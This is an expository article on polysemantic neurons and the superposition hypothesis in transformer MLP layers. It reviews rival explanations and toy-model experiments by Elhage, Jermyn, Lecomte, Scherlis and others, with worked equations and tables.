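# Polysemantic neurons and superposition in transformer MLP layers: what architectural changes reveal

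## Polysemantic neurons and the explanations offered for them

A polysemantic neuron is a unit of a neural network that responds to several unrelated properties of its input. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are common in transformers, the kind of network behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. They are an obstacle for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a trained network computes its output from its internal parts. Because these neurons do not each stand for one thing, researchers cannot describe a network neuron by neuron and then study the connections.

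The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons, so the properties have to share neurons. Several rival explanations don't involve a shortage of neurons. Examining a finished network rarely shows which explanation is right, because neurons would have mixed responses under all of them. Since 2022, researchers have also altered networks' activation functions, width, routing or weights, mostly to get neurons that people can interpret. The results also help distinguish between the explanations, which differ in how much performance a network should lose from such a change.

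### The MLP layer and its neurons

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For every token a transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers that passes from layer to layer and that researchers call the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it. Attention layers carry information between the vectors of different tokens. MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron) work on each token's vector separately. A survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), gives the standard form of an MLP layer as

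MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here x is the token's vector in the residual stream. The matrix W₁ turns it into a longer vector, going from 768 to 3,072 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 model. The layer then adds a constant vector b₁ and applies the activation function σ to each number separately. W₂ brings the result back to the original length, and the layer adds another constant vector, b₂. The simplest activation function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Many language models have instead used GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is close to z · sigmoid(1.7z).

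The layer's hidden vector is σ(W₁x + b₁). Each coordinate is a neuron, and its value on a given token is the neuron's activation. Recent models often modify this design. Llama 3 uses a gated variant called SwiGLU, and DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many smaller MLP blocks.

A feature here means a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Most work in the field assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed combination of coordinates whose size tracks how strongly the feature is present. A single neuron is a special case, a direction along one coordinate. There is no obvious reason to expect features to align with single coordinates, and in the residual stream there is no reason at all. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains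 this with a change of basis. Multiplying a vector by an invertible matrix M and building M⁻¹ into the matrices that read it next leaves the output unchanged, but every coordinate now holds a different mixture. Individual coordinates therefore have no special standing in a vector surrounded only by linear operations. The residual stream is such a vector, leaving aside the normalisation steps between layers.

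The argument fails for the hidden vector of an MLP layer because the activation function acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives roughly (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). An arbitrary rotation of the neurons therefore doesn't preserve the network. Researchers say that the hidden vector has a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture itself makes the neuron axes different from all other directions.

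A privileged basis also favors learning features that align with neurons. If two independent features sit on separate neurons, the activation function can apply a threshold to each without disturbing the other. The residual stream has no such basis, so one would expect its coordinates to mix several features, but the same mixing in an MLP layer needs explaining. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a later paper from largely the same group, says that a privileged basis makes it meaningful to ask whether a neuron is interpretable but does not guarantee that it is.

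### What polysemantic neurons look like

The cat-and-car neuron comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier used for years as a test case for this kind of research. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe the neuron as responding to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether it detected something cats and cars have in common, perhaps a shape or a texture, they generated images that activate it as strongly as possible. The images contained recognisable eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, so the neuron was responding to several separate features rather than a subtle shared one.

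Some neurons in language models respond to even less related inputs. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons, one of which responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a neuron in GPT2-Medium that responds strongly to commas in lists, adjectives like "small", "lame" and "tired", and some prepositions. Neuroscientists call a similar phenomenon in the brain mixed selectivity.

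The difficulty grows when researchers try to follow a computation through the network. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider individually.

Researchers usually identify a polysemantic neuron by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for distinct groups among them. This method can mislead because people find patterns easily. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Bolukbasi and colleagues applied the same method to random directions in a network and found coherent patterns about as often as for real neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore sets a stricter standard, under which the neuron must be strongly active for two distinct concepts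 and changing its activation must alter the model's behaviour with respect to both.

Some neurons also only appear polysemantic. A neuron that fires for "bank" in both the financial and the river sense may be responding to the word itself, before the model has distinguished the two meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) separates such cases from the rest and finds that most neurons active for both senses of a word encode the word form, so common measures overstate how much features share neurons. A neuron may also track a single concept that people have no name for. Someone who had never heard of entropy, for example, would struggle to see what warm gases and mixed gases have in common. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in *Softmax Linear Units* that they cannot rule out a deep commonality between a cat's paw and the front of a car, but they find it simpler to suppose that the network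 has grouped unrelated things. That explanation seems even safer for Korean text and HTTP requests.

### The superposition hypothesis

Polysemanticity is an observation about how neurons respond, and superposition is a hypothesis about why they respond that way. People in the field sometimes use the two words interchangeably, but a network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition.

Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions that later layers can still read. A layer with m neurons has room for at most m perpendicular directions, but it can fit many more if they are allowed to overlap slightly. In high-dimensional spaces, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. If there are more features than neurons and every feature has a direction, at least one neuron has to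 take part in two features.

The price is interference, the error in reading one feature caused by other active features whose directions overlap with it. Write the activations as a sum of feature directions, h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where each f is the strength of a feature and each w is its direction, scaled to length one. The natural way to read feature i is to project h onto the direction wᵢ, which gives

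wᵢ · h = fᵢ + (the sum, over all other features j, of fⱼ times the overlap wᵢ · wⱼ)

Interference is the sum of the contributions from other active features whose directions overlap with that of the feature being read. The Welch bound, a classical result that Shi and colleagues review, limits how small these overlaps can be. With 512 neurons and 4,096 features, at least one pair of directions must overlap by 0.041 or more, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. If all overlaps were about that size and ten other features were active at strength 1, the interference could reach 0.41 at worst, but it would usually be much less because positive and negative contributions partly cancel. With a thousand active features, it would typically be larger than the signal.

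For this reason the hypothesis depends on sparsity, the assumption that any one feature is absent from most inputs, as Korean text is absent from most web pages. Sparse features rarely occur together, so they seldom interfere. The hypothesis also depends on the activation function, which can set small unwanted signals to zero before the next computation. Elhage and colleagues suggest in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a small network approximately simulates a much larger one in which each feature would have its own neuron. They also trained small networks on artificial data with known features and showed that superposition arises in them.

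The smallest example has two features and one dimension. Shi and colleagues work it out in full. Let f₁ and f₂ each be 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and let the network store only their difference:

h = f₁ − f₂

The two features have directions +1 and −1, so they overlap as much as two directions can. A later layer reads f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). If each feature is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, there are four cases.

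| f₁ | f₂ | Share of inputs | h | ReLU(h), read as f₁ | ReLU(−h), read as f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 98.01% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.99% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.99% | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readout is right in the first three cases. It fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and the layer looks empty. That happens on 1 input in 10,000, or about 0.5% of the inputs on which either feature is present. The readout explains about 99% of a feature's variance, and this share approaches 100% as the features become rarer.

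The scheme works badly without the ReLU. The best linear estimate of f₁ from h is 0.01 + h/2, which gives 0.51 instead of 1 when f₁ alone is present, and −0.49 instead of 0 when f₂ alone is present. This estimate explains exactly half of the variance of each feature, and making the features rarer doesn't help. The two features are separated by the nonlinearity, so a researcher who tests a layer only with linear methods can miss features that the network can easily recover.

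An alternative to sharing is to store f₁ faithfully and give up on f₂. This has an expected squared error of 0.01, since it is wrong whenever f₂ is present. Sharing has an expected squared error of 0.0002, which is fifty times smaller. In general, if p is the probability that a feature is present, the expected squared error is p for storing only f₁ and 2p² for sharing, so sharing has the lower error whenever p is below one half. Training that reduces error therefore favours sharing in that range.

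The single dimension in this example takes negative values. A coordinate of the residual stream can do this, but a neuron's output just after a ReLU cannot, so superposition in MLP layers more often has to take the form of features spread over several neurons in different combinations. In an illustration from Black and colleagues, neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, while neuron B responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A neuron in the next layer that adds their activations and subtracts a threshold will fire for car wheels, which activate both, but not for the other four things, which activate one each. Interference is still possible, because a picture with a cat's ear and a dog's nose also activates both neurons and makes the next-layer neuron fire when there is no wheel.

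Shi and colleagues define superposition without reference to neurons. They require that the features' directions overlap and that a single readout can recover every feature to a stated accuracy. To establish the full hypothesis for a given layer, one would have to show that more features can be recovered in this way than there are dimensions. Finding polysemantic neurons, however many, does not show that the features' directions overlap or how many features can be recovered.

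Nobody has shown superposition in a large language model as a whole. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still calls it "a hypothesis, not an established fact" in such models. The most cited evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. These directions are often much easier to interpret than neurons. But sparse autoencoders can also find interpretable directions in layers without superposition, and the number of directions they return depends partly on how many the researcher asked for. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues wrote in *Softmax Linear Units* that researchers often treated superposition as the default mainly because it seemed more compelling than the alternatives.

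### Other explanations

The simplest alternative is misalignment, in which there are enough dimensions for all the features to have directions at right angles to each other, but those directions do not line up with single neurons. For example, if two features each have their own neuron, rotating the feature directions by 45 degrees turns them into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), where a negative entry means that the neuron drops below its usual level. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the features do not interfere and reversing the rotation recovers them exactly. This is not superposition by the definition in Shi and colleagues, even though the neurons appear polysemantic. Bereska and Gavves (2024) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that misalignment can occur even with a privileged basis, although they adopt superposition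 as their working hypothesis.

The privileged basis is an argument against misalignment because it should encourage features to align with neurons, but the strength of this effect is unclear. If features rarely occur together, letting them share a threshold does little harm to the network's performance, so the pressure to separate them may be too weak to overcome noise in training. Mixing features is also sometimes useful for the computation itself. For example, an MLP layer cannot multiply two quantities x and y directly, but it can approximate squares with a few ReLUs, and xy equals ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. The natural solution therefore has some neurons that respond to x + y and others that respond to x − y. Someone who tests these neurons with x and y separately will call them polysemantic, even though only two quantities are involved and the layer has enough capacity for both. This could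 account for neurons that mix related quantities, but it probably doesn't explain a neuron that responds to both Korean text and academic citations, since no calculation seems to need their sum.

A second kind of account attributes polysemantic neurons to the history of training. *Incidental polysemanticity* (Lecomte et al., 2023) showed in a small network that two features can end up on one neuron because that neuron happened to be the best match for both when training began. This occurs even when there are enough neurons for every feature, so the sharing is unnecessary, as it is under misalignment. Misalignment spreads a feature over several neurons, whereas incidental polysemanticity puts whole features on a single neuron. Lecomte and colleagues present the idea as an addition to superposition and leave open how much of the polysemanticity in real networks is incidental.

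Both accounts, like superposition itself, assume that features are directions, but some may not be. Shi and colleagues review work by Engels and colleagues, who found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year on circles, each in its own two-dimensional plane. Altering the activations within those planes changed the models' answers to questions about dates, so the models seem to use the circles. No single direction corresponds to a circle. A neuron that measures position along one axis of the plane will be active for several neighbouring days and inactive for the others, and calling it polysemantic would overlook the circle. This interpretation is disputable, because a circle can also result from several ordinary features squeezed into a plane.

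Black and colleagues have a more general objection to directions. In a purely linear network, multiplying a layer's activations by a constant would change the strength of what they represent but not its content. When they scaled up the activations of a layer in InceptionV1, however, the meaning changed in later layers, and the network classified a picture of a cougar as a cheetah. Scaling pushes some later neurons over their thresholds, which adds new content. Black and colleagues propose describing a network by the regions of activation space within which the same neurons are on, and they report that such regions can have a single meaning where a direction has several. They don't discard directions altogether, and in their example the network still chose a big cat. For the MLP neurons in question, non-linear features seem better suited to explaining why no description fits some neurons than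 why a neuron responds to four clearly distinct kinds of text.

The remaining explanation is grouping without superposition. Several features activate the same neuron, and nothing else in the layer distinguishes them, so the neuron's output indicates only that one of them is present. Bricken and colleagues argue that training encourages this in language models, because representing several features vaguely can reduce the loss more than representing one precisely and ignoring the rest. Grouping and superposition look the same in a list of a neuron's top examples, but features in superposition can still be recovered separately from the layer, as in the table above, while grouping loses the distinction between them.

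These explanations can all be true at once, of different neurons or even of the same one. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis et al., 2022), which treats a layer's dimensions as a limited resource that features compete for, also acknowledges that polysemanticity has causes other than an excess of features. According to Shi and colleagues, no one has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained language model.

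### What each explanation predicts

A designer can try to prevent polysemantic neurons by building a layer that penalises features for sharing a neuron, so that each feature must either have its own neuron or be lost. The explanations for polysemantic neurons predict different results for such a layer.

If superposition causes polysemanticity, then polysemanticity is useful to the network, and removing it should hurt performance. Features that used to share space no longer fit, and the network has to drop some of them. In the two-feature example, forbidding the shared code raises the expected squared error from 0.0002 to 0.01. Elhage and colleagues made the general prediction in *Softmax Linear Units* before describing their own attempt to remove polysemanticity. Extra width should restore performance, since a second neuron in the example would bring the error down to zero. Anything that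 lets the features overlap again, even unnoticed, should also restore performance, but it would bring back superposition too.

Misalignment predicts little or no loss, because the feature directions can be rotated to match the neurons without discarding information or dropping any features. The exception is a computation that needs mixtures, like the multiplication above, where banning mixed neurons could force the network to use a clumsier method. Incidental polysemanticity also predicts little or no loss, and perhaps even a gain, since Lecomte and colleagues think accidental sharing can leave a network stuck in a worse solution than it could otherwise reach. They suggest that small changes to training might remove the sharing. For example, one could copy a polysemantic neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise and continue training, in the hope that each copy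 would take over one of the features.

Widening a layer has different effects under the two hypotheses. Superposition should become unnecessary once the layer has about as many neurons as features. Accidental sharing fades much more slowly, because chance collisions continue until the number of neurons is roughly the square of the number of features, which is a million neurons for 1,000 features. So a layer that is several times wider and still has many polysemantic neurons may have too few neurons for its features, or it may have enough and be sharing them by accident.

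A drop in performance is not conclusive either, because a new activation function may be harder to train for reasons unrelated to features. If widening the modified layer recovers the lost performance, experimenters should also widen the original layer by the same amount and compare the gains, since extra width improves almost any network.

The explanation that some features are not directions leads to the least definite prediction. For example, a feature that represents the weekdays as a circle cannot move onto one neuron. A network under pressure to use few neurons at a time would probably split the circle into segments, with one neuron for each day or pair of days. Those neurons might look clean even though the feature was never a list of separate items. Whether the split hurts performance depends on whether the rest of the network relied on the circle.

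Grouping makes the sharpest prediction, which is about the neurons rather than performance. If the designer allows only one neuron in the layer to be active at a time, features can no longer be spread over combinations of neurons, so overlapping codes like the one for car wheels become impossible. The neurons should then each respond to a single feature if superposition, misalignment or both caused the mixed responses, but stay polysemantic if grouping did. Under grouping, Korean text and HTTP requests should still activate the same neuron, even when it is the only one active.

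## Small networks whose features are known

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, so nobody can compare their number with the number of neurons. Researchers have therefore trained small networks on artificial data, choosing what the features are and how often each one occurs. The trained weights then show how the network represents them. Because each feature is a number in the input, such data also avoid the confusion between a word and its meanings that *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* found in text.

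### Storing features in too few dimensions

The best-known networks of this kind are those that Elhage and colleagues trained for *Toy Models of Superposition*. The input x is a list of n features. Each feature is 0 with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. A matrix W compresses the list into a hidden vector h of m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and the transpose of W expands it again:

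h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is wᵢ, the direction of feature i in the hidden vector. Multiplying by the transpose projects h back onto each of these directions, and the bias b adds an adjustable constant to each output. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, which here is a weighted squared error summed over the inputs:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts. It reflects that some features help a real network much more than others. For example, a floppy-ear detector helps a classifier that has to tell dog breeds apart.

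One set of networks had 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. When every feature was always present, the network gave the five most important features perpendicular directions and did not store the other 15, for which the bias supplied the average value. A version without the final ReLU did the same at every level of sparsity. With the ReLU, the network began to store more than five features as they became rarer, at first in opposite pairs like the two features that shared one dimension above. The less important features paired up first, and eventually all of them shared dimensions. In a smaller network with five features and two dimensions, when each feature was absent 80% of the time, four features formed two opposite pairs and the fifth was left out. At 90%, the network stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

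The ReLU makes this possible by changing the cost of interference. Without it, the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(wⱼ · wᵢ)², where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features

The first sum shrinks as more features get a direction of full length, and the second grows whenever two directions overlap. In a linear network, the gain from an extra feature never makes up for the overlap it causes. With the ReLU, and with a single feature present at strength 1, the second sum becomes Σ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · wᵢ + bⱼ)². A negative overlap now adds nothing to this sum, because the ReLU turns the false reading into zero. This explains why opposite pairs come first. In a pentagon, each direction also has a positive overlap of 0.31 with each of its two neighbours, but a negative bias can push such small readings below zero. The bias also lowers the true feature's reading, and longer directions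 make up for this. Errors remain when several features are present at once.

Elhage and colleagues tested a network with two features and one dimension, varying the second feature's importance from a tenth of the first's to ten times as much, and the frequency of both features from 100% down to 1%. The network switched abruptly between leaving out the second feature, giving it the whole dimension and storing it opposite the first. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved a version of this case without biases and found that when both features are common and important, they can also take the same direction with the same sign. In this arrangement, which is grouping rather than superposition, the hidden vector records only their sum, so the network cannot recover their separate values.

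Networks also grouped features that always occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent three such pairs in two dimensions. When the features were present on less than about 5% of inputs, all six kept separate directions, and the members of each pair lay side by side. When they were present on 25% to 50% of inputs, each pair merged into one direction. The same architecture can therefore produce superposition or grouping, depending on how often features occur and whether they occur together.

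Superposition can also store only a limited number of features. If each feature appears as often as before, adding features means that more are present at once, so a network cannot use all the nearly perpendicular directions in a space. Elhage and colleagues apply to their toy model results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. They obtain an upper limit that grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, although it is considerably higher when features are rarer.

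### Toy models with neurons

These hidden vectors have no privileged basis. To get neurons in the sense used for MLP layers, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each row of W now shows directly which features feed a neuron. Networks with ten features and five neurons were hard to train well, so for each case they present, the researchers trained 1,000 networks and kept the one with the lowest loss.

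| How often each feature is present | Neurons with one feature | Neurons with several | Features represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 50% or more | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| about 20–50% | 3 | 2, sharing 3 features | 6 |
| 15% | 2 | 3, sharing 5 features | 7 |
| 12% | 1 | 4, sharing 6 features | 7 |
| 5–8% | 0 | 5, sharing 8 features | 8 |
| 4% or less | 0 | 5, sharing 10 features | 10 |

At 20–50%, the three most important features have their own neurons. The other two neurons represent three features, and the combination of active neurons shows which one is present, as with the car wheels earlier. The layer therefore contains both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, as layers in real networks do. In the last row, all ten features fit because each activates a different pair of neurons, and five neurons form ten pairs.

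The hidden ReLU does nothing useful in this network, which is a weakness in a model of an MLP layer. If the hidden layer has its own biases, training makes them positive, so the neurons stay above their thresholds and behave linearly. The researchers therefore trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature, a task that requires the ReLU, with features now ranging from −1 to 1. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the straightforward solution takes two neurons per feature. The networks had 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features without sharing. When features were present 30% of the time or more, all neurons were monosemantic. At 3%, a few highly polysemantic neurons handled features of low importance, and at 0.1% every neuron was highly polysemantic.

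At the frequencies in between, many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for others. Such a neuron's strongest activations come almost entirely from its main feature, so a researcher who looks only at top examples would call it monosemantic. Elhage and colleagues note that many neurons in language models look similar, with clear top examples and a mixture of meanings at lower activations.

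The absolute value is easy to compute in superposition because each output depends on a single feature. Shi and colleagues review a result by Adler and Shavit on certain families of yes-or-no tasks with sparse inputs. A fixed-depth network that can compute every task in a family needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers. Experiments on storage may therefore overstate how many features an MLP layer can handle, since the layer's purpose is to compute new ones.

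### How features divide the dimensions

Feature capacity measures how much of a dimension each feature gets. For feature i it is

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²

where ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ is the dot product of two directions and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all others has capacity 1, and a feature the network ignores has capacity 0. Two features stored in one dimension as +1 and −1 get 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 each. The features of a regular pentagon get 2/5 each, which adds up to the two dimensions they occupy. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis and colleagues prove that the total can never exceed the number of dimensions.

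Capacity doesn't depend on how the directions sit relative to the neurons, so it detects superposition and ignores misalignment.

Elhage and colleagues, who call the same quantity dimensionality, measured it in networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. The values clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a regular shape: 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for an opposite pair, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/8 for a square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees). Opposite pairs dominated over a wide range of sparsity. They suspect that this geometry is at least partly specific to their toy model.

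Scherlis and colleagues treat training as dividing a fixed total capacity among features. At the best division, a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature whose share is between 0 and 1. A feature gets a full dimension if extra capacity would reduce the loss by more than that amount all the way up to 1, and nothing if even the first addition would reduce it by less. The most important features therefore get their own dimensions, less important ones share, and the least important are not represented. Features share dimensions only if returns diminish, meaning that each addition to a feature's capacity reduces the loss by less than the one before. If returns increase, each feature gets a full dimension or none.

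To see when returns diminish, they worked out a case with squares in place of ReLUs. The network has to compute Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, but it has fewer neurons than features. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

(k − 1) Σᵢ(‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ(wᵢ · wⱼ)², where the second sum again runs over pairs of different features

The first sum measures how badly the network represents the features, and the second measures interference. Their relative weight depends on the kurtosis k, the average of xᵢ⁴, which is large when a feature is usually near zero but occasionally extreme. A normally distributed feature has k = 3. A feature that is usually 0, and takes one of two opposite values with probability p, has k = 1/p. If such features are present 1% of the time, k is 100. The first sum then has a weight of 99 and the second a weight of 2,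 so the network does better by accepting interference than by failing to represent features.

Sharing dimensions never helps when k is 3 or less. Above 3, features share if their importance lies between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ, where the cutoff λ depends on how many dimensions are available. For k = 100, this range is from about 0.02λ to λ. A feature that is important enough still gets a full dimension. With six features and three neurons, for example, a feature at least 2.5 times as important as each of the other five gets one no matter how sparse they are.

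Experiments with several other activation functions gave broadly the same pattern, but the boundaries moved. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, who worked on the capacity paper, replicated parts of the Elhage study and reported in a comment on it that the conditions for sharing looked quite different with different activation functions. A designer may therefore be able to reduce polysemanticity by changing the activation function while keeping the same data and number of neurons.

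### Polysemantic neurons with room to spare

The polysemantic neurons described so far all came from networks with too few dimensions or neurons for their features. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) gave their networks plenty of neurons but kept the input compressed. This resembles a transformer, where an MLP layer has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions.

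The data had 512 features, each present in one input in 64, so an average input contained eight. A fixed random matrix compressed the features into 64 numbers. The network used a matrix, a bias and a ReLU to map these numbers to 1,024 neurons, then a second matrix to produce the output. In the main task, the network had to recover all 512 features. In a second task, it had to produce a different random compression of the same features, and in a third, it had to recover the absolute values of features that could be negative.

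The researchers measured how monosemantic each neuron was by switching on one feature at a time and dividing the neuron's largest activation by the sum of its activations over all features. A neuron that responds only to two features, and equally to both, scores 0.5. They called a neuron monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

Networks that differed only in learning rate, which sets the size of the steps in training, all reached the same loss on the main task. But those trained with small steps had many polysemantic neurons, while those trained with large steps had mostly monosemantic ones. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the last four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. Training had settled into different solutions, and Jermyn and colleagues lean weakly towards the view that no path of equally good networks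 connects them.

The monosemantic neurons had negative biases and the polysemantic ones had positive biases. The researchers therefore started every bias near −1. This left no neurons active at first, so training had no signal to follow, and they let the biases shrink slowly towards zero until neurons began to fire. They switched this shrinkage off for the second half of training so that the final network would be a solution to the original problem. Networks trained this way became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with a loss comparable to that of the unmodified networks. The method did about as well as the more common L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the activations to the loss. It also worked with GeLU if the initial weights were small enough.

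A negative bias helps because features interfere with each other in the compressed input, so a weak signal for one feature is more likely to come from other features than from the feature itself. The bias keeps the neuron from activating on these weak signals. In one network, the monosemantic neurons did not activate until a feature reached a strength of about 0.4. When the researchers made features rarer, from one input in 64 to one in 256, the threshold fell to about 0.3. Where a feature had two neurons, the second made the estimate of the feature's strength more accurate at high values.

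Some polysemantic neurons remained even in these networks. There were 33 when the input had 32 numbers, 65 when it had 64, and 130 when it had 128. Together they raise each output slightly, in proportion to the strength of its feature. This operation is nearly linear, so it needs about as many neurons as the input has numbers. Each of these neurons would look like a jumble of features on its own, but what they do as a group can be described exactly.

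In the networks trained with small steps, most polysemantic neurons fired for most of the features, and the researchers could not work out what these neurons compute. Neither a shortage of neurons nor two features landing on the same neuron by chance obviously explains this pattern. Misalignment might explain it, but nobody tested that.

Jermyn and colleagues also varied the number of neurons. As it increased, the loss fell until there were about as many neurons as features and then hardly changed, while the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising. They also compared ordinary networks with networks of the same width that started with negative biases, which made them more monosemantic. There was no visible difference in loss with 16 to 128 neurons. The more monosemantic networks had slightly higher loss with 256 to 512 neurons and lower loss with more than 512. The slightly higher loss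 is expected under superposition, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that monosemanticity did not increase the loss even with fewer neurons than features.

The other tasks partly confirmed these results. The second compression task worked much like the main one. On the absolute-value task, with 2,048 neurons, the more monosemantic networks had a lower loss, but producing them reliably required either a high learning rate or slower shrinkage of the biases, in addition to negative initial biases. On the main task, the method failed when features were very common. Once an average input contained about 128 features, or two for every number in the input, almost no monosemantic neurons were left. The change was gradual, unlike the abrupt switches in the Elhage networks.

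Extra neurons also require more computation. The researchers tried to avoid this by keeping only a fixed random subset of the connections. Even modest sparsity of this kind raised the loss so much that ordinary, fully connected layers did better for the same amount of computation. They describe the attempt as naive and think a more careful design might succeed.

### Features that collide by chance

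The mechanism of incidental polysemanticity is known in detail. In *Incidental polysemanticity*, Lecomte and colleagues trained a network that computes ReLU(WWᵀx), with no biases and at least as many hidden neurons as features. Each training input contained exactly one feature, at strength 1. The hidden layer had no activation function. Instead, an L1 penalty on its activations made the neuron axes special by favouring representations that use few neurons per feature.

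Every feature starts with small random weights to all the neurons. Training pushes each weight up in proportion to its size, while the penalty pushes every weight down by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink to zero. The threshold between them rises as training goes on, until each feature has a nonzero weight to only one neuron, usually the one that had the largest weight at the start.

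Two features collide if they have their largest weight on the same neuron. If the weights have the same sign, each feature produces a false reading of the other, and training shrinks both weights until at least one feature loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU at the output removes the false readings, so training does not separate the features, and they keep sharing the neuron even though others are unused.

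If 1,000 features each landed on one of 1,000 neurons at random, most would share a neuron with another feature. A feature is alone only if the other 999 all miss its neuron, which has probability (1 − 1/1,000)⁹⁹⁹, or about 37%. On average, about 368 neurons would hold one feature, 368 would hold none, and 264 would hold two or more.

The count by Lecomte and colleagues also accounts for signs. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, each pair collides with probability 1/m, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so they expect about n²/4m polysemantic neurons. For 1,000 features and 1,000 neurons, this gives 250. Each neuron can hold at most two features, one for each sign, so 500 features share a neuron and the other 500 have one to themselves. The share of features that end up alone is about 50% instead of 37% because when two features with the same sign collide, one of them moves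 to another neuron. The formula matched experiments fairly well for 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. It predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in the network with 256 neurons and four in the network with 4,096.

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the work, reports that noise in the neurons can have the same effect as the penalty.

It is less clear whether this happens in MLP layers. A reader of the original report objected that the features never occur together in the training data, and predicted that polysemanticity would drop sharply, perhaps to zero, if they did. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that the result depends on this assumption but defended it as fairly realistic, since most unrelated features rarely coincide. The collisions also persist only because one feature makes the neuron positive and the other makes it negative.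 A neuron with a ReLU cannot be negative, so two features sharing it would have to be told apart some other way. The report suggests that context could do this if the two features never occur in the same kind of text.

### From toy networks to language models

The toy experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition, and that it can produce polysemantic neurons in a layer with more neurons than features. How much of either occurs in language models depends on quantities nobody has measured in those models, especially the number of features and how their frequency and importance vary. Elhage and colleagues list these among their open questions, along with whether superposition would disappear in a large enough model. Language models also train on a different loss, cross-entropy, which may change the trade-offs between features.

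Elhage and colleagues point to some agreement between real networks and the prediction that rarer features share neurons more. In InceptionV1, later layers have more polysemantic neurons, and they detect features such as floppy ears, which are rarer than the edges detected by early layers. Neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic, which would make sense if that layer detects very specific things like the word "die" in German as opposed to English. Both observations are weak evidence against incidental polysemanticity, however, because rare features also seldom occur together, so accidental sharing does no harm.

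The studies also differ on whether removing polysemantic neurons raises the loss. An L1 penalty on the hidden activations removes superposition from the Elhage networks but raises the loss, because the networks in effect drop features below a certain importance. Elhage and colleagues expect a large increase in language models too, since these contain information about people who are probably mentioned less than once in a million tokens. Jermyn and colleagues, using networks with more neurons than features, removed most of the polysemantic neurons without raising the loss. They also tried SoLU, an activation function that Elhage's group had designed to make the neurons of language models easier to interpret, but stopped without clear results because the toy networks behaved so differently with it.

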